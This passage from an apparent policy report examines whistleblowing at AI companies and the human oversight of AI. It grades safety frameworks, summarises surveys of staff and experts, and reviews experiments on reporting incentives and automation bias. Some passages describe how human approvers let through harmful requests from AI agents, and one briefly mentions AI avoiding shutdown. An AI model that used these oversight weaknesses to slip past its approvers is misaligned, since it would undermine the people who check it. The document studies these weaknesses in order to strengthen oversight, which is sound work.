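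The people who receive reports need expertise too. In 2025 OpenAI told the institute that its investigators could consult the company's AI experts in confidence. In its July answers, xAI selected none of the listed ways to obtain technical expertise. An expert can help investigators assess a report about a strange transcript, provided the expert did not design the test that the reporter is questioning.

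### A study that graded the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, using only the framework's text, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

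The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One group, governance, covers decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency, and risk culture, including whether staff can speak up.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
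| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The study found it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic's scores apply to its May 2025 framework, which it has since replaced.

Scores are low partly because the standard reflects practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, well above Anthropic's 49%. Companies' governance rules are therefore probably not weak because nobody knows how to write better ones.

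California's law may encourage companies to word their frameworks vaguely. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a promise to "consider" something is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create legal liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

### Promises and practice

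A published policy shows what a company promised, but not whether it kept the promise. A company can score badly because its policy is thin, even if its practices are careful, and a company with an impressive policy can ignore it. As an example of the second problem, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

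The grading study also gave credit for having a process on paper, regardless of its quality. A company could earn credit for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacked the expertise to find a fault.

Whistleblowing policies have the same weakness. Many insiders interviewed by AIWI did not know or understand their company's reporting system. The index's reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies, citing, among other things, a disputed dismissal at OpenAI. They found the largest mismatch at Meta, which scored full marks for its list of the forms of retaliation it prohibits. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir critical of the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

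## What experts, AI company staff and workers say in surveys

A company can publish a sound whistleblowing policy and still receive no reports because staff have never read the policy or do not believe it. Surveys of staff are the main way to find out which reason applies. Other surveys cover whether experts think the safeguards would reduce risk, and how well prepared workers in general say they are to use and check AI.

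### How experts rate the safeguards

The most detailed expert ratings of whistleblowing and approval rules date from August 2024. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to rate 27 measures. The 76 who completed the survey said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including from weapons of mass destruction), and harmful bias.

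The team recommended eight measures. The share of respondents who agreed with a measure varied by risk, and the table gives the lowest and highest shares for six of the eight.

| Measure | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports and security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before release | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
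| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 51–78% |

Whistleblower protections have the narrowest range of all eight measures, as experts expected them to help about equally with every kind of risk. This makes sense because an insider can report any danger, including one that nobody wrote a test for. Some respondents commented that insiders would find threats to democracy or critical sectors harder to identify. That is less of a problem when the evidence is a single alarming test result, as in the waterworks example.

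In the survey, whistleblower protections meant that a company has no restrictive non-disparagement agreements and has a comprehensive policy with clear reporting routes and a promise not to retaliate. The ratings therefore don't show what respondents thought of statutes such as SB 53.

Uuk and colleagues did not report a separate rating for multi-party authorisation. They grouped it under governance structures with board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards and internal audit, so a respondent who valued only internal audit would still have agreed. Intolerable risk thresholds are closer to a strict approval rule, because an outside body sets a limit and the company must halt development and deployment as soon as a model crosses it. Several respondents doubted that companies facing competition would stop.

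The 27 measures did not include staff training or AI literacy. The closest measure was safety drills, in which a company practises its emergency plan. When the team asked what else regulators could require, respondents suggested AI literacy programmes and ethics training for developers.

All these percentages come from respondents who were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions set aside most of the problems described in earlier sections. Several respondents objected that the measures' value depended on these conditions, and Uuk and colleagues accept that their survey may overestimate the practical effect. One respondent said that governance structures in finance were often gamed or ineffective.

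The sample also leans towards people who are likely to favour regulation. About 80% were academics or non-profit staff. Six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited. Another 29 people began the survey but did not finish it. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between measures mean little. Agreement also shows only that a respondent expected a measure to reduce risk, not by how much or whether they thought it worth the expense and effort.

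### Expert surveys since 2024

Respondents gave these ratings more than two years ago, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. An earlier survey, described in GovAI's *New Survey*, asked experts in 2023 about a long list of practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and found broad support for many of them. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either one, and researchers have mostly asked about AI's dangers instead.

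A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025 and found that existential risk was not their main worry, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. In another survey a year later, more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a researcher might also want a slowdown because of lost jobs or disinformation. The surveys used different samples and questions, so the two results do not establish a trend.

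Support for slowing down suggests that many researchers would accept rules that delay a release, but it is weaker evidence that they would support any particular rule. For example, someone who wants frontier development to stop may see very little value in a safety committee's approval.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the expert survey most relevant to education, covered 111 AI experts, including graduate students and published authors. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Those who knew least about safety were the least worried about catastrophe.

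That pattern supports the earlier point that staff can understand a model thoroughly and still not know which results should alarm them. It does not prove that teaching people about safety would make them more concerned, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

### What AI company staff know about their reporting channels

Staff at frontier developers are hard to survey. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are placed to see the most serious problems, and they have good reason not to prove their identity with a work email address. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview recorded soon after AIWI launched its transparency campaign in July 2025, Koch gave early results from an anonymous survey of these insiders:

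- 55% did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have.
- The vast majority had received no training on internal reporting.
- About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

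In the earlier reporting inequality, the last answer puts a, the chance that a report changes something, close to zero for external channels. Stronger legal protection alone would do little for people who feel this way. Respondents strongly supported a single dedicated office for AI reports, which might help with both problems if its staff understood the technology.

AIWI sent separate survey links for each company through its own network and later added a public call. People who know a whistleblowing charity may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, and a small, self-selected group is more likely to answer unanimously than a whole workforce. But AIWI's contacts should also know more about whistleblowing than most staff, which makes the 55% more striking. That figure may have fallen since Anthropic published a policy and OpenAI expanded its own.

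Some respondents were uneasy even asking about their company's whistleblowing procedures. One told AIWI that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire". A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took the training on internal reporting. Training that identifies possible whistleblowers will put off the people who most need it. A company can avoid this by training everyone, so that attendance doesn't reveal who has a concern.

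Another respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. An employee who is no longer invited to important meetings will have more trouble proving retaliation than one who loses their job.

AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and disclosure channels. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

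The survey's design shows how anonymity and reliability conflict. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for contradictory responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a cautious employee may well notice the inconsistency.

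Surveying AI companies cannot replace surveying their staff. The Future of Life Institute asks companies 16 questions about whistleblowing for its index, but a compliance department can truthfully answer that a hotline exists without knowing how many engineers have heard of it.

### Silence in the wider AI industry

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

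The fear of losing equity fits the earlier calculation, in which shares were most of what the tester stood to lose by reporting. But the 82% is weak evidence about safety reporting. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure could include an engineer who said nothing about an exaggerated sales claim. It also included anyone who had stayed silent even once, even if they had raised many other concerns. The respondents were AI workers in general, whose stakes may differ greatly from those of staff at frontier developers.

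Researchers at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but often lacked the authority, incentives or support to fix them, according to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*.

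This appears to conflict with AIWI's finding that about half of insiders doubt their own judgement of risk, but the two results may concern different kinds of risk. An engineer can check a wrong output against the right answer, but needs to know about attacks as well as models to judge whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help with an attack. Training would help more with judging attack risk, while dealing with wrong outputs calls for the authority to act on them.

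Executives may not realise that employees are staying silent about AI errors. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees described in HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Executives who hear no complaints can easily conclude that there are no problems, so boards have reason to ask staff directly, through the kind of anonymous survey that the EU's code of practice suggests.

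### Saying one would report, and reporting

People are far more likely to say they would report misconduct than to report it. Safecall, which runs whistleblowing hotlines, polled employees for *Employee Whistleblowing* (2024), and 94% said they would report malpractice. In the international survey summarised in IEAI's *Ethics at Work* (2021), only 57% of employees who had been aware of misconduct said they had raised it.

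The gap of 37 percentage points is only a rough guide, because the two surveys covered different people in different years. Some employees who kept quiet may also have known that a colleague had already reported the problem. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because a hypothetical report carries no risk and few people like to tell a pollster that they would do nothing. In a real case, the evidence is usually less clear, and the person responsible may be a friend or a manager.

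Similarly, in Safecall's own figures, 94% of respondents said they would report malpractice in general, but only 69% said they would report fraud and 61% bribery. Willingness was lower when the question named an offence, even though the questions were all hypothetical.

When asked about sexual misconduct, 47% of respondents said they would report it to their line manager and 14% to an independent whistleblowing service. If AI staff behave similarly, many warnings will first reach someone like the manager in the waterworks example, whose bonus depends on the release date. Training only the compliance team to handle reports would then miss most of the people who receive them.

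In the 2021 survey, 43% of employees who had spoken up said they had experienced retaliation. This is close to the tester's assumed 50% chance of dismissal, but IEAI's figure covers every kind of retaliation, so the chance of dismissal must be lower. A survey of current employees may also miss people who have already been forced out, which would make the figure too low. Some respondents may have blamed their report for a setback that had another cause, which would make it too high.

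### Training and knowledge among workers and the public

The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study used in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Only about two in five reported any training in AI. Among employees who used AI at work, about two thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

The survey took place around the start of 2025, just before the EU's AI literacy duty took effect, so it provides a baseline but cannot show whether the duty worked. Relying on unchecked output is not always careless, since it matters far less when someone asks for a synonym than when someone overseeing loan decisions approves an application.

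A later edition of the employee survey, the Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work*, found that 30% of employees worldwide knew of AI ethics guidelines or standards at work, while 71% knew of written standards for business conduct in general. Awareness of AI guidelines was 54% in information and communications technology and 45% in finance, and ranged from 68% in India to 17% in Japan. Some of those who knew of no AI guidelines presumably worked for employers that had none, which better communication would not fix. Not knowing the rules can also cause harm. In the survey that HRreview reported, more than a third of employees had uploaded confidential or sensitive company information to public AI tools.

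The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, describes the public's knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so readers have more reason to be cautious about the poll's policy questions than about this finding.

There is less evidence about officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected systems with roughly human-level general ability within a few years. More than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they considered acceptable. Officials who take the risk seriously may be more willing to read a whistleblower's report, but being concerned does not mean they can tell a sound test result from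 a flawed one.

Self-ratings would not settle the matter for officials or anyone else. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) measures workers' capability with AI partly by how broadly they say they use it. By that measure, someone who hands every task to a chatbot and never checks the answers could look highly capable. Automation bias is especially hard to detect by asking, because people who accept a wrong answer usually do not know it. A survey can count people who admit to skipping checks, but counting those who check and miss the error requires a test in which researchers know which answers are wrong.

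## Controlled experiments on reporting, training and approval

In an experiment, researchers know which machine outputs are wrong and who has broken the rules, because they set up the task. They also decide at random who gets a reward, a lesson or a second approver, so if the groups behave differently, the treatment is a more likely cause than the kind of people in each group. But experiments are less realistic than surveys of working staff. Most of the participants here were students or members of the public, many playing for a few dollars or euros, and none was deciding whether to release an AI model.

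### Rewards, fines and instructions to report

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) ran the broadest comparison of incentives, with 505 participants at a German university. In each group of five, one person could raise their own payoff from 100 points to 120. This also gave a second person 20 extra points, cut a third person's payoff to 60 and left a fourth person's unchanged. The fifth person did not see the choice, but could take points from the wrongdoer if one of the others reported it. Reporting cost the reporter 6 points, worth €0.30.

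Some groups were offered a reward for reporting or faced a fine for staying silent. Others were told only that people who knew were obliged to report. The table gives the share willing to report.

| Incentive | Everyone | People who gained | People unaffected | People who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction only | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
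| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

Staff at a frontier developer usually resemble the people who gained, since their equity rises in value if a release goes well. Without an incentive, only 12% of the people who gained made a report. The instruction raised this to 47% and cost almost nothing, which supports writing a clear duty to report into company policy. However, each figure in the last three columns is based on only 15 to 18 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

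Fines worked slightly better than rewards, but Schmolke and Utikal doubt that this would hold outside the laboratory. A regulator can fine someone for staying silent only if it finds out what that person knew, and it needs whistleblowers because it lacks such information.

In a second experiment, with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied how the misconduct affected the person who received the report. 76% of the victims reported when the recipient had also lost points, but only 41% did when the recipient had gained. Victims were right to expect less from recipients who had gained, who took an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 73 for recipients who had lost. The manager in the waterworks example is also a recipient who gains, because the manager's bonus depends on the release date.

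Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, divided 471 participants in California into members of the public and small firms of one manager and two employees. Each firm first did team tasks to create some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public $1. Reporting this cost an employee $2.50, and in some sessions it also earned a $5 reward.

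Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew about the harm and whether people could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| What the public knew and could do | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send messages | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
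| Aware of the harm, could send messages | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting by an average of 36 percentage points when the public was unaware of the harm and 21 points when it was aware. They had no effect in the condition shown in the third row of the table. Butler and colleagues can only guess why, but one possibility is that employees who wanted to help visible victims felt that being paid made reporting less altruistic.

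A warning about an unreleased model concerns a harm the public cannot yet see, so the first two rows are probably the better guide for AI. In those rows, the prospect of public judgement made people less willing to report. This supports keeping a whistleblower's name confidential even when the law forbids retaliation.

Rewards can also backfire among real colleagues. Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on their co-workers' attendance. Among employees who had heard what penalties absentees might face, 15% reported an absence without a reward and only 10% with one. When Fiorin guaranteed that nobody would pass the reports to the government, a reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. People seem to dislike being paid to harm someone they know. A safety tester who likes the team behind a model might feel the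 same way, although a report that only delays a release harms a colleague much less than one that costs them their pay.

### Legal protection and false reports

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) allowed false accusations, unlike the two laboratory experiments on rewards. Its 648 participants in Hamburg each played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could break a rule at a third party's expense, an employee could report the employer truthfully or falsely, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee. About half of the employees were unproductive, and the employer earned more by replacing them.

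In the main comparison, 120 participants played without legal protection. Another 120 played under a rule that employers could not dismiss anyone who had made a report, whether true or false.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unproductive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% |
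| Productive employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that nobody detected | 29% | 38% |

Protection therefore led more employees to report misconduct, but prosecutors investigated a smaller share of the reports and so missed more misconduct. Protection also did not deter employers from breaking the rule.

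The prosecutors' payoffs explain part of their reluctance. Investigating a true report left a prosecutor 10 points better off than ignoring it, while investigating a false one left them 20 points worse off. If p is the share of reports that are true, investigating pays when

10p > 20(1 − p)

which means that p must be above two thirds. Without protection, 71% of reports were true, so a prosecutor who cared only about money would investigate them all. With protection, the share fell to 58% and the same prosecutor would investigate none.

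Mechtenberg and colleagues then tried protecting employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Few employees now made false reports, and 76% of reports were true. Prosecutors should have gone back to investigating nearly every report, but they investigated only 79%. They seem to have distrusted protected whistleblowers more than the facts justified. The rule would also work badly in practice, because courts can take years to confirm misconduct, leaving the whistleblower unprotected until then.

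The results were somewhat better when employers had no financial reason to replace unproductive staff. Protection then raised the reporting of real misconduct from about 50% to more than 90%. Employers with unproductive staff also broke the rule less often, in 32% of cases instead of 50%. But false reports rose steeply here too, and prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports.

These figures probably exaggerate how many false reports a real law would attract. Employees in the experiment who made a false report faced no penalty or damage to their reputation, and were guaranteed their job for the round. California's SB 53 protects only people with reasonable cause for their belief, and the EU directive penalises those who knowingly lie. The prosecutors' behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a real office that receives more reports, of more mixed quality, may also start to ignore good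 ones.

### Warnings about automation bias

Research on training overseers began largely with aviation. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were.

The aid did not report 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those 6 events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

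Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, all of whom had the aid. One group was told they could check its instructions against the gauges, and a second that they had to. A third also had to check, but first received a short lesson on automation bias, which explained the two typical errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Wrong instructions caught, per 100 |
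|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 36 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 45 |
| Told they must check, plus the lesson | 2.59 | 57 |

The last column is calculated from the share of wrong instructions that students followed. Students who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of 6 wrong instructions, or 64%, so they caught 36 in every 100. Students who had the lesson followed 43% and caught 57 in every 100.

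Suppose an AI agent makes 100 harmful requests, and for each one the approver could open a log that shows the problem. If the lesson worked as well as it did in the simulator, the approver would stop 57 requests instead of 36, and 43 would still go through. Because each group had about 32 pilots or crews, the true gain could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 more requests stopped per 100.

The lesson was the only remedy that helped. Telling students that they must check made no statistically reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. A "please review carefully" notice in a company's approval window is therefore unlikely to help much.

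Even the lesson did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce. They missed about 31 in 100 of those, whatever their training. The lesson taught them to doubt the aid's announcements but not to look for events it had missed. The safety committee in the waterworks example makes the same error if it trusts a dashboard on which every score is green.

### AI knowledge and short courses

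Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge and experience of AI affected reliance on it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could then change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

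The researchers assigned the advice at random but could only measure participants' existing knowledge of AI, so the pattern does not prove that teaching someone about AI would move them along the curve. If it did, a half-hour introduction could be worse than none, because it might give a cautious beginner just enough confidence to rely on AI too much.

In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some secondary-school students a short written lesson on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time. The lesson did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read it rejected more of the correct suggestions.

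The text seems to have made students more suspicious without improving their judgement, which is the danger of training noted earlier. Skitka counted only the wrong instructions that students followed and the events they missed, so it is unclear from the simulator results whether the aviation lesson had the same side effect.

Longer courses do not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. One group then diagnosed six cases with sound advice from ChatGPT, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Because every doctor had taken the course,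 the trial cannot show whether it helped.

Experiencing a system's failures seems more promising than reading about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Because the experiment was so small, it is better evidence that such training can change checking habits than that it reliably prevents errors.

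Repeated use alone does not seem to be enough to teach people to spot an algorithm's bad advice. In an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, summarised by Walter (2023), participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Researchers similarly report in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Practice probably needs to show people clearly which advice was wrong. Companies can do this by planting errors and revealing them afterwards.

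Little is known about how long these effects last, since Skitka tested students in the same session as the lesson. The best available comparison is *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021), in which people played a game that taught them the tricks used in fake news. Players became better at recognising these tricks, and the effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested them regularly. Without regular testing, it was no longer significant after two months. If training on automation bias fades similarly, a yearly course would leave approvers unprepared for most of the year, whereas a few planted errors each month might keep them alert.

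### Reading a code of ethics

Many companies rely on written principles rather than practice. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this approach on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants decided what to do in 11 short scenarios, and some were first told to consider the code of ethics of ACM, a large professional association for computing. Their decisions did not differ noticeably from those of the control group.

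This differs from Schmolke and Utikal's finding that a bare instruction raised reporting from 33% to 55%, possibly because their instruction specified exactly who had to tell whom, and when. A code of ethics offers general principles that readers must apply themselves. "Tell the safety committee the same day if a model passes this threshold" is therefore more likely to work than "put the public interest first". McNamara and colleagues also asked only for hypothetical decisions, and developers who knew the right answer without reading the code of ethics would have had no room to improve.

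### Second approvers, accountability and time pressure

Skitka's experiment with 144 students also tested whether two people catch more machine errors than one. Forty-eight students flew alone, and the other 96 flew in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs followed about as many wrong instructions and missed about as many unannounced events as the individuals.

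Across the whole experiment, students followed 54% of wrong instructions. If two people erred independently at that rate, and either could stop the pair from acting, the pair would follow only 29% of wrong instructions. The pairs in the experiment followed far more, which by the two-approver calculation set out earlier means that their errors were highly correlated or that one member left the checking to the other.

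In Skitka's pairs, however, only the pilot pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems at the same time. This was not a true two-person rule, because nobody had to give a separate verdict before the pair could act. The setup was closer to copying a busy colleague in on an approval than to requiring two officers to each turn a key. Skitka mentions a companion study at NASA in which automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs.

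A second approver can also make deliberate wrongdoing easier. In Schikora's (2011) *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, participants played officials who could accept a bribe, and corrupt behaviour increased when two officials had to decide together. Two people who both stand to gain can reassure each other and share the blame. Two executives with equity in the same company face a similar situation when they approve a release, so an approver with no stake in the outcome is likely to add more protection than a second executive.

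Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional pilots and found that imposed accountability had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same link between feeling accountable and checking among both students and pilots.

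Professional pilots may already assume they are responsible, so that an experimenter's reminder adds nothing. Careful people may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check for errors, in which case feeling accountable is not what prevents the errors. The pilot result gives AI companies reason to doubt that signing a form will by itself improve an approver's judgement. The form still records who made the decision, which helps later investigations.

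Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more frequent. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the experts relied more on bad advice and their accuracy fell further. The same may happen to approvers who can adjust a number, but most approval steps only let them approve or refuse, so the result may not apply directly.

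### Professionals overseeing discriminatory AI

In a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair.

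The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not bias based on nationality. In this experiment, improving the AI reduced discrimination more than human oversight did, although the professionals' own biases still affected the outcome.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the two systems, but they may have followed few recommendations from either. In an earlier account of the project, EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy design unit, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". If so, the problem would be that the professionals could not tell good advice from bad, rather than that they relied too much on the AI. A warning about automation bias would do little to fix this, and might make them ignore the fair system too.

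Discrimination is also hard to see in a single decision. A recruiter who reads one recommendation to reject a woman may find it reasonable, because the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. An organisation could show overseers such comparisons or have a separate auditor make them.

Participants' motives mattered as well as their skill. According to the European Commission's record of the project, they said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A bank could meet the AI Act's requirement for competent, trained overseers and still get poor oversight if its staff believe the bank prefers them not to intervene.

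### From students and simulators to AI company staff

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to AI companies than its size. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared hypothetical and actual reporting decisions among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Broadly the same factors influenced both, but to different degrees. In particular, employees underestimated how much the threat of retaliation would affect them. A student's decision to give up $2.50 to report a stranger is therefore weak evidence of what a tester would do with $2 million in equity at stake.

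Laboratory rewards are also unusually attractive, because participants knew the exact amount, were certain to receive it if they reported, and got the money the same day. A real whistleblower may wait years for a share of a fine that a regulator might never impose. The experiments support the general claim that rewards can increase reporting, but legislators cannot use them to work out how large a reward AI staff would need.

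Automation bias probably carries over to AI engineers. It appeared in students and also in professional pilots and doctors, who were experts in the tasks they were overseeing. AI engineers know more about how models fail than any of these groups, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that extensive knowledge offers some protection. But engineers also have more experience of models being right. The AI systems in most of these experiments were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

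The aviation results apply better to approving an agent's actions than to approving a release. A release committee can ask for more tests and consult people who disagree, so it should catch more errors. But Skitka's students had gauges that were always correct, whereas a release committee may have no reliable way to check a reassuring test report.

Real harms are also much rarer than the errors in these experiments. The simulator's aid gave a wrong instruction in about one of every 16 events, and half of ChatGPT's suggestions in the school experiment were wrong. If only one agent request in 10,000 is seriously harmful, an approver may go months without seeing one, and will probably be less alert than a student who met six errors in just over an hour. The figure of 57 caught per 100 may therefore be too high for rare harms, even straight after the lesson.

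## Records of reporting programmes and approval systems in use

Whistleblowing offices, hotlines and approval prompts leave records of decisions people made with their own jobs, money and data at stake. A laboratory can't reproduce those stakes. But nobody randomly assigned these people to report or stay silent. Most records also begin when somebody speaks up, so they leave out colleagues who saw the same problem and said nothing.

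### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. The researchers filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where the sources were inconclusive. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is given as 57–67%.

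| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Apparent moral motive | At least 87% |
| Apparent grudge | At least 33% |
| Apparent financial motive | 27% |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

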